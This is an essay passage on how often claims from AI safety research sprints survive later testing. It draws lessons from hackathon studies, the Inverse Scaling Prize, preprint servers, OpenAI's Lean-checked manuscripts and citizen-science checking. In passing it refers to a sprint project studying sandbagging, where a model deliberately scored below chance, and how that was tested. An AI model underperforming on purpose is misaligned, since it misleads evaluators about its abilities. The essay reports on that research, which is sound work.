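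Researchers know more about what happens to software from hackathons. Nolte, Chounta and Herbsleb (2020), in *What Happens to All These Hackathon Projects?*, studied 592 projects from 73 events in spring 2018. About 35% of the projects had at least one change to their code on GitHub after the event. The share fell to 17% by the sixth day and to 3.55%, or 21 projects, after five months. It Will Never Work in Theory's *Do Hackathon Projects Change the World?* (2021) summarises a study of 11,889 student projects in the United States, of which 7% had any activity six months later.

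These percentages are close to Apart's 4.5%, but only by coincidence. Nolte and colleagues measured whether people kept working on their projects, and a team can abandon a program that works. A research team may likewise drop a true finding because term has started, or keep working on a false one for a year. GitHub activity also misses teams that moved their code elsewhere or used the idea in a new project, as Nolte and colleagues acknowledge.

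The study is more useful for judging which teams will do follow-up work. Just over half of the teams had written down concrete plans to continue, yet very few were still changing their code five months later. A sprint report's promise of further experiments is therefore weak evidence that anyone will run them. Winning one of a few prizes at a large event was associated with more work in the first six days, but not in the following months. Teams lasted longer if their members had varied skills that suited the project, or if they planned to find users or funding.

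Other people may use the work after its creators have stopped. *The Secret Life of Hackathon Code* traced code from 22,183 projects and found that about a third of the pieces of code written during the events appeared in other projects. Claims can also spread without further work by the original team, as the MIT classroom exercise did.

### Comparison: the Inverse Scaling Prize

Software projects don't make claims that a later test can refute. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a months-long contest rather than a sprint, did collect such claims. It sought tasks that show inverse scaling, where language models do worse as they get larger or train on more data. In one winning task, models were told to end a quotation beginning "Absence makes the heart grow" with the word "heavy". Larger models were more likely to ignore the instruction and prefer the familiar ending, "fonder".

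*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest whose entrants had to submit at least 300 examples, along with results from GPT-3 models of several sizes. The organisers then tried the tasks on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, which kept entrants from choosing examples that worked only on GPT-3. They also paid people to answer a sample of questions from each winning task, and these people agreed with the official answers at least 98% of the time. The organisers received 99 submissions over two rounds and awarded 11 third prizes of $5,000 each. They gave no second or grand prize, partly because many of the tasks did not convincingly show that failure would matter in the real world.

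Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, soon tried the 11 winning tasks on PaLM, a family of Google models. Training the largest took about five times as much computation as training any model in the contest. Only four tasks still showed inverse scaling. On six others, performance fell as the models grew and then rose again, which Wei and colleagues call U-shaped scaling. On the last task, larger PaLM models did better.

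The same experiments give a survival rate of 36% or 73%, depending on what counts as survival. Four of the 11 tasks stayed inverse. On another four, which were U-shaped, McKenzie and colleagues' descriptions indicate that performance rose again but the largest PaLM model still did worse than the smallest. Counting those as survivals too brings the total to eight of 11.

| What counts as keeping the pattern | Winning tasks |
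|---|---|
| Performance still falls at the largest PaLM model | 4 of 11 |
| The largest PaLM model does worse than the smallest | 8 of 11 |
| Performance still falls when the prompt includes one solved example | 0 of 11 |

The last row changes the task, because the original prompts for most tasks had no solved example of this kind. It is a fair test of whether the problem is easy to avoid, but not of the claim as worded. Wei and colleagues altered the contest's prompts in the first version of their paper and later switched to the exact originals.

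Results from other models complicate the count. GPT-4 did well on one of the four tasks that still showed inverse scaling with PaLM, but badly on the quotation task, which Wei and colleagues had counted as U-shaped. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini on nine of the winning tasks. All three scored above 98% on a logic task where large models in the contest had often scored near zero. The study varied how long the models reasoned, not how large they were, so it cannot settle the original claim about size, but it does show that good models can now do some of the tasks.

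The prize's general claim, that larger models do worse on some tasks, has held up better than many of its examples. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found inverse scaling on 7.7% of benchmark problems, and attributes it to how the models were prompted rather than to a basic limit on their abilities. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) rechecked 375 cases in which a smaller vision-language model had beaten a larger one, asking both to reason step by step. The smaller model kept a clear lead in 96 cases, and the larger one moved ahead in 101. One good example is enough to support a claim that something happens on some tasks, so an audit that accepted such broad wording would find a high survival rate.

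None of these percentages can be used as a survival rate for sprint claims. The winning tasks had passed checks on several families of models, which few weekend projects could run, so sprint claims would probably do worse under equally hard tests. The contest's findings about the models of 2022 were mostly sound, but the assumption that the trend would continue often failed. A team that tests one small model and writes about "language models" makes a similar assumption. Wei and colleagues also tested only the winners, so their results don't cover the other entries.

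### How many positive results are true

Many positive results can be wrong even when every team is honest. Suppose teams test 100 ideas, of which 20 are true. Their experiments are small, so they detect only half of the true ideas, which gives 10 correct positive results. They also wrongly pass a tenth of the 80 false ideas, which gives eight false positives. Only 10 of the 18 positive results, or about 56%, are therefore correct.

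These numbers are made up, and nobody knows the right ones for AI safety sprints. Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter most.

| Assumptions | True positives | False positives | Share of positives that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 10 | 8 | 56% |
| Only 10 of the 100 ideas are true | 5 | 9 | 36% |
| Tests detect 80% of true ideas | 16 | 8 | 67% |
| Tests wrongly pass 5% of false ideas | 10 | 4 | 71% |

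The second row is the most worrying for events that reward novelty, because surprising ideas are less likely to be true. In the original example, the teams also get 82 negative results, of which 72 (88%) are correct. The negative results are much more reliable than the positive ones but less likely to win a prize or appear in a newspaper.

The survival rate can be lower still. If other teams repeated the 18 positive experiments with equally small samples, they would again detect half of the 10 true ideas and wrongly pass a tenth of the eight false ones. On average, about six of the 18 claims would survive, a rate of 32%, although 56% of the claims are true. If the new teams ran larger experiments that detected 90% of true ideas and passed only 5% of false ones, the rate would rise to 52%. A low survival rate can therefore reflect poor retesting as well as poor original work.

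Even in large replication projects, the replication rate depends on how replication is judged. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) repeated studies from the social and behavioural sciences and assessed the results by 13 methods. Their estimates of how often the findings replicated ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%.

### Why prizes can inflate effects

Choosing the most striking result also exaggerates the size of an effect. Suppose 20 teams independently test a technique that really raises a model's accuracy from 45% to 55%. Each team collects 50 answers with the technique and 50 without it. With so few answers, a team's measured gain would typically miss the true gain of 10 points by about 10 points in either direction. The average across the 20 teams would still be close to 10 points, but the highest result would typically be about 29. If judges gave that team the prize, the headline claim would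 be nearly three times the true gain, and a careful retest would probably find a much smaller one.

Because of the same selection, the best of the 20 teams would typically report a gain of about 19 points even if the technique did not work at all. Larger samples greatly reduce this exaggeration. If the technique worked as before but each team collected 200 answers per condition, the highest result would fall from about 29 points to about 19.

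Real hackathon teams usually study different questions, so a result may stand out because the effect is large. Judges who score rigour may also mark down a tiny sample. Both reduce the exaggeration but don't remove it, because among projects of similar merit the lucky ones will still look best. Tyner and colleagues found the same tendency in a literature that favours positive results. The median correlation was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. They had expected some decline because they tried to replicate only positive findings.

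Organisers of machine learning contests guard well against lucky winners by showing entrants their scores on one set of data during the contest but deciding the final ranking on another set that they keep private. Marot, Rousseau and Xu (2023), in *Towards impactful challenges*, describe an entrant whose program automatically submitted slightly altered versions five times a day, the most the rules allowed. The entrant finished first on the public data but seventh on the private data. The winner's lead held up on the private data, so such a check does not always overturn the result. Sprint organisers could similarly test the top few projects on new prompts, or on a model the teams had not used, before announcing the prizes.

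### An audit that would give a real rate

An audit team should begin with a complete list of reports, including those that won nothing. Public summaries are a poor starting point. *Results from the AI x Democracy Research Sprint* (2024), for example, describes the four winning projects and mentions that there were 19 other entries. The organisers held the event to get demonstrations of AI's risks to democracy, so projects that found no danger may have been less likely to win.

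The team should draw separate random samples of prize-winning reports and other reports from the full list. Transparent Replications, a psychology project, picks recent papers at random from leading journals so that its results reflect the state of the field. Separate samples would also show whether prize-winning claims survive more often than others. If a tenth of all reports win prizes, and 60% of winning claims survive but only 40% of the others do, the overall rate is 42%. If the team examined equal numbers of each and didn't weight the two groups by their share of all reports, it would report 50%.

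Before looking at later evidence, the auditors should copy one headline claim from each report word for word. They should also record the model, the kind of claim and the result that would count as survival. Otherwise, auditors who already know the later results can choose a broad or narrow reading of the claim to fit them. For the Inverse Scaling Prize, the same PaLM results gave a survival rate of 36% or 73%, depending on how the claims were read. Reports that contain only a tool, a dataset or a proposal may make no testable claim, and the auditors should count these separately.

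Two people should do this coding independently, without knowing which reports won prizes, and a third should settle disagreements. Even finding the claims is difficult. *The novelty exposed* (2026), an audit of 40 technical reports on AI models, used two language models from different companies to independently list what each report claimed as new. The lists shared 51 claims, and another 53 appeared on only one list. After a third model settled the differences, 73 claims remained. Sprint auditors could avoid some of this trouble by taking only the main claim from each report, but they should still publish how often the coders agreed.

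The auditors could then search for later tests by other people, but they would also need to run their own tests on a random sample of claims, with more data than the original teams had. Researchers choose to retest claims that seem important, suspicious or easy to check, so the claims they test will not represent the rest. If the auditors tested 60 claims and half survived, the 95% confidence interval for the survival rate would run from about 37% to 63%.

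Some of this work takes little effort. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) rechecked seven claims and assumptions from its own study of how language models describe the structure of prompts. Only one remained strongly supported, and the problems with the others were found without any new data. Sprint teams make such checks possible when they publish their raw outputs. Auditors should not wait too long, because by August 2026 ten of the 15 models named in the study were no longer available to query.

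AI agents could reduce the cost of new experiments, but a person would have to check their failures, because counting an agent's mistakes as refutations would make sprint claims look worse than they are. In *RECLAIM* (2026), which tested whether agents could reproduce the claims of machine learning papers, 72 runs succeeded. In 46 others the agent ran the wrong experiment, and in 38 it measured the wrong thing. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), an agent called Faraday failed to reproduce several results that its developers were confident were sound.

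Finally, the auditors should report the number of untested claims separately, and distinguish claims nobody has tested yet from claims nobody can test because the model is no longer available. Suppose they follow 150 claims, find adequate tests of 30, and judge that 12 survived. The survival rate among tested claims is 40%, but only 8% of all the claims have survived a test so far. If all 120 untested claims would survive testing, the survival rate for all 150 would be 88%.

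## How preprint checks compare

Preprint servers do no more than hackathon organisers to test claims before posting them, but they keep much better records afterwards. Readers can usually see a preprint's earlier versions and whether its authors have withdrawn it, and why.

### What moderators look for

Most AI preprints appear on arXiv, which relies on hundreds of volunteer experts to moderate submissions. According to its help page *Volunteer Moderators*, they quickly check that a paper fits its subject area and is scholarly. If a submission looks acceptable, the moderator does nothing and the paper goes online. arXiv says this is not peer review. Moderators can refuse plagiarised or falsified work, but they don't rerun experiments or give authors feedback.

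arXiv's current rules also let it decline course projects and research proposals. In 2023 it posted the pandemic study by Soice and colleagues, who themselves called it a classroom exercise. The paper had the sections and references of a research article, and a quick check for scholarly form would find little wrong with it.

Two other servers, bioRxiv for biology and medRxiv for health research, screen for plagiarism, unscientific content and material that could endanger public health. medRxiv asks authors for more, including ethics approval, registration of clinical trials, and statements about funding, competing interests and access to data. Neither server judges whether a finding is correct.

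Preprint servers also have to screen for danger quickly. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue that bioRxiv puts speed ahead of the in-depth risk assessment typical of journals. They searched 52,713 bioRxiv preprints for terms from official lists of dangerous pathogens and techniques and found 2,361 matches. They then had GPT-4.1 score the titles and abstracts of the 1,000 most recent matches, and it flagged 232 for at least one kind of sensitive content. This 23% rate applies only to preprints that matched the search terms, not to bioRxiv as a whole. The researchers also had no large-scale human check of the scores, and a second model's average score for the screened papers was about a sixth of GPT-4.1's. The study is therefore better evidence that sensitive topics appear in open abstracts than of how often they do. A sprint can screen for danger more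 strictly than a preprint server, since the organisers of the April 2026 biosecurity hackathon reviewed every submission for information hazards and could hold back code.

### New limits at arXiv

In October 2025, arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that its computer science section would consider review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. A position paper argues for a view. arXiv described the change as stricter enforcement of existing rules. In a statement quoted by the technology news site 404 Media, it blamed a flood of papers that generative AI had made "fast and easy to write". The Decoder noted that ordinary research papers are unaffected.

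Under this rule, a team that questions a chatbot for an hour and reports the answers has written a research paper, which needs only a brief check by a moderator. A position paper on AI policy that cites the experiment, or a critical review of it, needs peer review first. The rule may reduce the number of weak papers that amplify a finding by citing it, but it can also delay careful criticism.

A year later arXiv limited each author to two new submissions per calendar month and three active submissions at once. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called this a stopgap while arXiv works out what to expect of authors who use advanced AI tools. The server received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Even 500 moderators would have had about 80 papers each that month. Despite the limit, submissions rose to 42,000 in October, according to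 Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

Individual sprint teams will rarely reach the limit, but an organiser posting a whole event's reports from one account would reach it immediately. Posting the 70 projects from the January 2026 hackathon on AI manipulation this way would take almost three years.

### Versions and withdrawals

Authors can replace an arXiv paper with a new version whenever they find a mistake or collect more data. All earlier versions stay public, as *To replace an article* explains, so readers can follow the sandbagging project's wording from its first preprint to its third. But a citation without a version number is ambiguous. Gopal and colleagues added their statement about the extra virology training only in their second version, so two people could cite the same paper after reading different defences of it.

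When authors withdraw a paper from arXiv, arXiv adds a new version that is marked as withdrawn and has no link to the full text. The authors must give a specific reason, which arXiv displays publicly. Under *Withdrawing an article*, they cannot withdraw a paper merely because they are updating it or have sent it to a journal. The older text remains available below a withdrawal banner.

bioRxiv and medRxiv also keep the original manuscript, and they try harder to warn people who reach it indirectly. bioRxiv's *Preprint withdrawals* (2023) describes a watermark on the PDFs of all earlier versions and, since August 2023, the word "Withdrawn:" at the start of the title in the data that search engines and academic indexes use. Someone who finds the paper through a reference list will therefore probably see the warning. A person who saved the PDF before the withdrawal will not.

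*WithdrarXiv* (Rao, Young and colleagues, 2024) collects more than 14,000 papers withdrawn from arXiv up to September 2024 and sorts the reasons into ten categories, from critical errors to policy violations. arXiv then held about 2.5 million papers, so roughly 0.6% had been withdrawn. The error rate is surely higher, since authors mostly decide for themselves whether to withdraw, and many faulty papers stay up because nobody has checked them or because their authors have moved on.

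bioRxiv and medRxiv let readers comment publicly under a preprint. arXiv's "Comments" field holds only notes from authors and staff, so a reader who finds a mistake has to write to the authors or publish the objection elsewhere.

### Two days in 2020

On 31 January 2020, researchers in Delhi posted the bioRxiv preprint *Uncanny similarity of unique inserts in the 2019-nCoV spike protein to HIV-1 gp120 and Gag* (Pradhan, Pandey and colleagues, 2020). They had compared the protein that the new coronavirus uses to enter cells with the same protein in related viruses, and found four short stretches that they believed were unique to the new virus. Each resembled part of an HIV protein. They wrote that the resemblance was unlikely to be a coincidence, and many people online took the paper as evidence that someone had engineered the virus.

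Scientists responded within hours, in comments on the preprint and on social media. The stretches were so short that similar ones turn up in many unrelated organisms, and a search only for resemblance to HIV will find it. On 2 February the researchers withdrew the paper, saying they intended to revise it in response to comments on their methods and interpretation. bioRxiv also posted a notice reminding readers that coronavirus preprints had not been peer reviewed.

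This correction was extremely fast, since a journal can take months to retract a paper. But the claim continued to circulate after the withdrawal. In April 2020 Luc Montagnier, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering HIV, told French audiences that the coronavirus contained sequences from HIV and cited the Indian researchers' work as support. Labels on a preprint help people who go back to it, but people who had only heard the claim had no reason to do so.

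The speed also depended on the subject. Thousands of virologists were looking for news about the virus that weekend, and they could check the claim with free databases in a few minutes. Few sprint reports have that many expert readers or are that easy to check.

### From preprint to journal

Most preprints that reach a journal keep much the same conclusions. *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley, Nanni and colleagues, 2022) compared about 180 bioRxiv and medRxiv preprints with the versions published in journals by the end of April 2020. The conclusions in the abstract changed noticeably in 17.2% of the COVID-19 papers and 7.2% of the others. Most of these changes adjusted the strength or detail of a conclusion without altering its substance.

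A larger and slightly later comparison, *Comparison of Clinical Study Results Reported in medRxiv Preprints vs Peer-reviewed Journal Articles* (Janda, Khetpal and colleagues, 2022), covers 547 clinical studies posted on medRxiv in September 2020. The preprint and the journal article had the same interpretation in 96.2% of pairs. Among the 535 pairs that gave a numerical result for the main outcome, about 19% gave different results in the two versions.

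These figures suggest that peer review rarely overturns preprints, but they don't measure how many claims would hold up if tested, because reviewers seldom repeat the work. Both studies also left out preprints that never reached a journal. Of the 1,399 preprints that Janda and colleagues began with, 1,077 had been published two years later, and the other 23% probably included a larger share of weak papers. Most of the people who wrote these preprints were professional researchers preparing a journal article, so we can't assume that 96% of the interpretations in newcomers' weekend reports would also get through review intact.

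### A server for hackathon reports

Biology already has a preprint server for hackathon work, BioHackrXiv. It grew out of the BioHackathons, week-long events in Japan and Europe where programmers and biologists build shared software and databases. Teams write their reports in a standard template with fields for the event's name and location, the project group and the address of the code repository. Moderators check that each report belongs on the server but do not review its findings.

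arXiv has no equivalent of BioHackrXiv's event field. The first page of a BioHackrXiv report shows that the work came from a hackathon, whereas readers of an arXiv paper depend on the authors to mention it early enough to be noticed. The BioHackrXiv template also supports CiTO's citation types, so a team can mark one reference as evidence and another as background.

BioHackathon projects are mostly tools, data formats and links between databases. If a tool doesn't work, its users will soon find out. A report claiming that models become less truthful when told to be friendly has no such users, so it could stay on a server for years without anyone testing it, even if it were perfectly labelled.

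### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, with results on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of them the next day, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two relied on a construction from it. OpenAI added a notice to each explaining the gap and revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing some proofs and correcting some statements. The mathematician Alex Townsend told Retraction Watch that more errors would probably turn up.

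OpenAI released its mathematics papers in a public code repository instead of on a preprint server. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes protocols for revising and citing the papers, drawn up with advice from an independent group of mathematicians. OpenAI says it also published statistics on how many problems the model had attempted. Sprint organisers rarely give the equivalent figure, which is how many things a team tried before it found the result it reported.

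OpenAI estimates that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. That is less time than a weekend team spends, so working quickly cannot be what makes a finding unreliable. It matters more whether someone else can check the result afterwards, and how thoroughly.

About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. None of the three withdrawn papers included Lean code. Lean has had a bug that affected the soundness of its checking, but that is a much smaller worry than an error in a long argument that only its author has read.

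Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, explains what people must still check themselves. Lean treats the statement of a theorem separately from its proof. Someone trying to state Fermat's Last Theorem might write that for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ*. That statement is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will accept it as a properly written statement but reject any attempted proof.

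Writing a formal statement that is easier to prove than the intended theorem is a more dangerous mistake, because Lean can then correctly accept a proof of the wrong thing. Someone has to compare the formal statement with the claim in the paper. That takes a minute for Fermat's theorem. For a recent AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, it means checking about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest ones.

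Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript offers a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary, so Lean has not checked the main result. OpenAI had not claimed that it had. A reader who took "comes with Lean code" to mean that the computer had checked the main result would have made the same mistake as someone who reads "presented at a workshop" as an independent endorsement.

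### Why model behaviour is harder to check

Sprint reports have the same gap between a headline claim and the narrower claim that someone verified. They also have no equivalent of Lean for checking the narrower claim.

DarkBench reports that chatbots showed dark patterns in 48% of cases. Rerunning the team's code on its saved answers and scores should give 48% again, which confirms the arithmetic. Using either of the team's other two AI scorers on the same answers gives a lower figure. The same chatbots may answer the same prompts differently, because their output is partly random. New prompts could change the figure by any amount, and the original chatbots may no longer be available within a year or two.

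A proof has none of these dependencies. It covers every case its statement describes, including those nobody has tried, and a correct proof from 2026 will still be correct when its author's model is obsolete. But a proof can also fail completely. One wrong sign invalidated three manuscripts, whereas a few mis-scored answers in DarkBench would have changed the percentage slightly. An experiment on a model can be roughly right, so correcting it often means changing a number or narrowing a claim rather than withdrawing the paper.

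Version histories are more useful for sprint reports than for proofs. A single "verified" badge would mislead, because it could refer to the arithmetic, the scoring or the general claim.

### Sprint report pages

| Feature | Typical sprint report page | arXiv | bioRxiv and medRxiv | OpenAI's mathematics repository |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable version | One PDF or an editable forum post, usually without a public history | Numbered versions, all public | Numbered versions, all public | Public revision history |
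| Status label | Prize or ranking | "Withdrawn" where it applies | Notice that peer reviewers have not certified the paper; "Withdrawn" where it applies | Notices on withdrawn papers |
| Correction notice | No fixed place, sometimes a reader comment | New version, or a public reason for withdrawal | The same, with a watermark on withdrawn PDFs | Notice on each withdrawn paper and a central log |
| Data and code | Often a link to code | Optional | medRxiv requires a statement on access to data | Lean code for about 45% of papers |

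Sprint pages do reasonably well on code, and some do better than arXiv on criticism. The page for the word-reversal entry shows the judges' doubts about the sample and main figure beside the work, whereas arXiv would not have shown them. Sprint pages are weakest on corrections. The sandbagging team's update on the limits of its method appeared in the comments under the organisers' post, so someone who read only the post would have missed it.

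The status label is the part of a sprint page most likely to mislead, because on many pages the only mark of quality is a prize. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-written Lean code, has a better label, which states that Lean has checked the proofs but a person still needs to verify whether the formal statements match the original papers. A sprint team could write an equally specific label in a minute, using what it knows by the last evening. The label could state that the work was made in 48 hours, tested on one model, scored by another model, and not repeated by anyone else.

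Journals can also flag unresolved doubts about a paper with an expression of concern. *Science* attached one to a well-known study which reported that talking to a chatbot weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 20%. According to Retraction Watch, the researchers had found inconsistencies in their data but said a reanalysis supported the findings. A sprint organiser could use a similar notice when a reader reports a serious problem after the team members have returned to their studies or jobs.

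Posting the report on a preprint server would provide a version history and a formal way to withdraw it. It would also make a weekend's work look like a journal article, an appearance that helped the MIT exercise spread as far as it did. The servers' notices cover only what authors say in their own papers. Soice and colleagues never wrote that chatbots let untrained people create pandemic viruses, so a correction to that headline had to come from The Decoder.

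## How citizen-science checks compare

In citizen-science projects, members of the public collect or sort data for researchers. The projects check each record, such as a bird sighting or a galaxy label, whereas preprint moderators look at a paper as a whole. Like sprints, these projects depend on many contributors whose skill the organisers usually don't know.

### Experts, filters and votes

*The Verification of Ecological Citizen Science Data* (Baker, Drury and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 259 projects that had contributed to published research on wildlife. It found no description of how 117 of them checked their records. Of the other 142, 118 relied on experts, 24 on agreement among volunteers and 14 on automated checks, with some using more than one method. Readers most need these descriptions when a project accepts records without a photograph, recording or specimen, but they were harder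 to find for those projects.

An expert who checks a sighting considers whether the species is rare or easily confused with another, and whether it is likely to be in that place at that time of year. A few projects also consider the contributor's experience or past accuracy. The expert then accepts the record, rejects it or asks for more evidence. This process is accurate but slow, and sightings from some regions wait a long time because no suitable expert is available.

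eBird, a worldwide project for recording birds, uses automated filters to decide which records its experts see. Volunteer reviewers set up a list of the birds to expect in a region at a given time, with a limit on the number of each. If someone reports a bird that isn't on the list, or more than the limit, the software flags the record and a reviewer asks for documentation. Kelling (2018), in *Improving Data Quality in eBird*, reports that the project had passed half a billion observations and that its 1,300 or so reviewers had examined almost 23 million. That took them more than 190,000 hours, or about 30 seconds per record. They were accepting 57% of what they examined. The other 43% were not necessarily wrong, since someone can see a rare bird and have no way to prove it.

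A filter misses mistakes that look ordinary, such as confusing two common sparrows. It can also block a real discovery, because a bird that has just moved into a new area looks like an error. In the review by Baker and colleagues, all 14 projects with automated checks also used another method.

iNaturalist, where people post photographs and sound recordings of wild plants and animals, relies on votes. Under the rules in *What is the Data Quality Assessment*, an observation needs a date, a location, a photograph or sound, and an organism that is not captive or cultivated. Other users then suggest what it is. When more than two-thirds of them agree on a species, the observation normally becomes "Research Grade". Two out of three is not enough, as loarie (2019) explained to a puzzled user in *2/3 identifiers agree, but observation not research grade*.

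Galaxy Zoo collects many more votes. More than 100,000 people sorted almost 900,000 galaxies by shape (Lintott, Schawinski and colleagues, 2008, *Galaxy Zoo*). Each volunteer read a short tutorial and had to label at least 12 of 15 test galaxies correctly. The website then showed them galaxies at random, with six buttons to choose from, and counted only their first vote on each galaxy. Each galaxy received about 38 votes on average. A galaxy entered the "clean" sample if it had more than ten votes and at least 80% of them agreed. Only about a third met this standard.

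### How often the labels are right

iNaturalist measured its accuracy in January 2024. It drew 1,000 observations at random and asked 1,232 experienced users to identify them again, of whom 887 did. According to iNaturalist's *We estimate the accuracy of Research Grade observations to be 95% correct!*, 534 of the observations were Research Grade. The checkers judged 95% of these correct and 2% (13 observations) incorrect, and were uncertain about the rest. *A larger experiment to learn about the accuracy of iNaturalist observations* (2024) repeated the test with 10,000 observations and again found 95%.

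The checkers could see the earlier identifications, so some may have gone along with a mistake. The average also obscures lower accuracy in difficult groups, such as common European fungi, where it was 81% (95% confidence interval 68% to 91%). Most observations on the site are of common species, many of which are easy to identify.

The same thing happens with galaxies. In most comparisons, Galaxy Zoo's clean labels agreed with professional astronomers' labels more than 90% of the time. Volunteers disagreed with one professional catalogue about which way the spiral arms wind in ten galaxies, and inspection showed that the catalogue was wrong about all ten. But volunteers had a harder task in *Radio Galaxy Zoo* (2015), matching radio signals to the galaxies that produced them. They agreed with experts 83% of the time on the clearest sources and 36% of the time on the least clear.

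### Independent and shared mistakes

Suppose three volunteers each identify a species correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right 51.2% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time (3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2), so a majority is right 89.6% of the time.

iNaturalist's stricter rule would require all three to agree. If there were only two possible species, they would do so 52% of the time, and 98.5% of those labels would be correct. The other 48% of observations would have to wait for more votes.

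But volunteers often make the same mistakes. Suppose one photograph in ten shows a look-alike that fools everyone, and volunteers err independently on the other nine. Each volunteer is still right 80% of the time, but adding more volunteers helps much less.

| Volunteers | Majority correct, independent mistakes | Majority correct, one photograph in ten fools everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
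| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 90.0% |

If volunteers all made the same mistakes, even a thousand of them could not exceed 90% accuracy. They would also agree unanimously on every misleading photograph, so the wrong labels would look the most certain.

Shared mistakes can come from software too. iNaturalist's software suggests a species, and a user complained in *Does 'Research Grade' actually mean anything?* that one click on the suggestion and one agreement is "a fairly low standard". If the same suggestion has misled the second person, the two votes provide little more evidence than one. Giving extra weight to reliable volunteers doesn't solve the problem if the project measures reliability by agreement with the majority. Galaxy Zoo tried such weights, and Lintott and colleagues warned that "people can agree on a wrong classification".

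### Correct labels and a wrong conclusion

Galaxy Zoo also produced a false result from labels that were nearly all correct. Seen from Earth, about half of all spiral galaxies should wind each way. In a companion paper, Land, Slosar and colleagues (2008) counted 18,471 anticlockwise and 17,100 clockwise galaxies in the clean sample. The difference was more than seven standard deviations, too large to be chance. If it were real, it would challenge the assumption that the universe looks much the same in every direction.

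To test whether the surplus of anticlockwise galaxies was real, the team showed volunteers mirror images. A real surplus would have become a clockwise one. In a random sample, however, anticlockwise galaxies outnumbered clockwise ones by 923 to 839 in the original images and by 905 to 864 in the mirrored ones. When the team counted only galaxies that met the clean standard in both versions, there were 739 of each. The volunteers or the website had caused the surplus.

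Hayes, Davis and Silva (2016), in *On the nature and correction of the spurious S-wise spiral galaxy winding*, found that volunteers hardly ever disagreed about which way a galaxy wound. The surplus of anticlockwise spirals arose earlier, when volunteers decided whether a faint galaxy had spiral arms at all. They were slightly more likely to count a doubtful galaxy as a spiral if it wound anticlockwise. When a program that ignored direction chose the spirals instead, the surplus disappeared, even though people still judged the direction. Collecting more votes or checking the labels one by one would therefore not have removed it.

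*Reanalysis of the spin direction distribution of Galaxy Zoo SDSS spiral galaxies* (2023) still reports signs of a real pattern across the sky, at just over two standard deviations. This is much weaker evidence than the original surplus seemed to be, and that surplus was an artefact.

### Transcripts instead of photographs

A full transcript, with the exact prompt, the model's version and settings, and the whole answer, is the closest thing a sprint has to a citizen-science photograph. Someone outside the team can use it to check what the model wrote and whether the team scored it fairly. Reruns by other teams correspond to repeated classification, but they also produce new answers to judge. The DarkBench+ team had several AI models score the same answers, which is closer to several volunteers voting on one photograph. Those models may have learned from much the same text, so their mistakes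 are probably not independent.

Research sprints could easily copy eBird's filters. Software could flag any multiple-choice score below what guessing would give, which would have caught the sandbagging model that started below 10%. A flag would only require the team to explain the result. eBird asks for more evidence when a record is surprising, whereas hackathon judges who score novelty may award a prize for a surprising result.

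Sprint organisers could also borrow iNaturalist's way of correcting a label without rejecting the observation. Of the 13 incorrect Research Grade observations in the first test, three had labels more specific than the photograph could support. Users usually correct this by moving the label to a broader group, such as the genus. Sprint claims tend to be too broad instead, so a reader could propose replacing "language models" with the name of the one model tested, and the report page could show the narrower wording once enough people agreed.

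These checks work well for capability claims. One complete transcript shows that a model can give a dangerous answer, just as one good photograph shows that a wolf was in a particular place. Most other claims about a model's behaviour are inferences from many records, and the inference can be wrong even if every record is sound. For example, the MIT classroom exercise had no control group, and perfect transcripts would not have made up for that.

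A sprint team needs its own version of the mirror test, in which it changes something and predicts how the result should change if the claim is true. The sandbagging team used matched pairs of prompts for this kind of test. Teams also need to record which answers they left out. The DarkBench+ team excluded safety refusals, and such a choice can affect a result just as the choice of which galaxies to count can.

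### Replication sprints

Later sprints could do some of this checking. The Institute for Replication already runs one-day Replication Games, where researchers re-examine published work in economics and political science. About three weeks beforehand, each team of roughly three to five people receives a list of about five papers and picks one. The team reads it, gets the data and code working, and plans its tests. *Replication games my retrospective*, a participant's account, says the events usually work best when organisers have already screened the papers for feasibility.

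In *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, Brodeur and colleagues (2026) report on 110 papers re-examined at these events or by teams the institute recruited separately. They call a claim reproducible if the original data and code give the same result, robust if the result holds under other reasonable analyses of the same data, and replicable if it holds with new data. About 85% of the claims were reproducible, and 72% of the statistically significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction under other analyses. The papers came from leading journals that require authors to share data, so sprint reports would probably do worse.

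Only 15 of the teams' reports used any new data. In ZBW's interview *More than just copying*, Abel Brodeur points out that nobody can repeat a randomised trial in another laboratory in a day. Sprints on AI models have an advantage because a team can collect thousands of new answers in an afternoon if the model is still available. The ARENA participant who repeated the sandbagging experiment showed that people can do useful work of this kind in a short course project.

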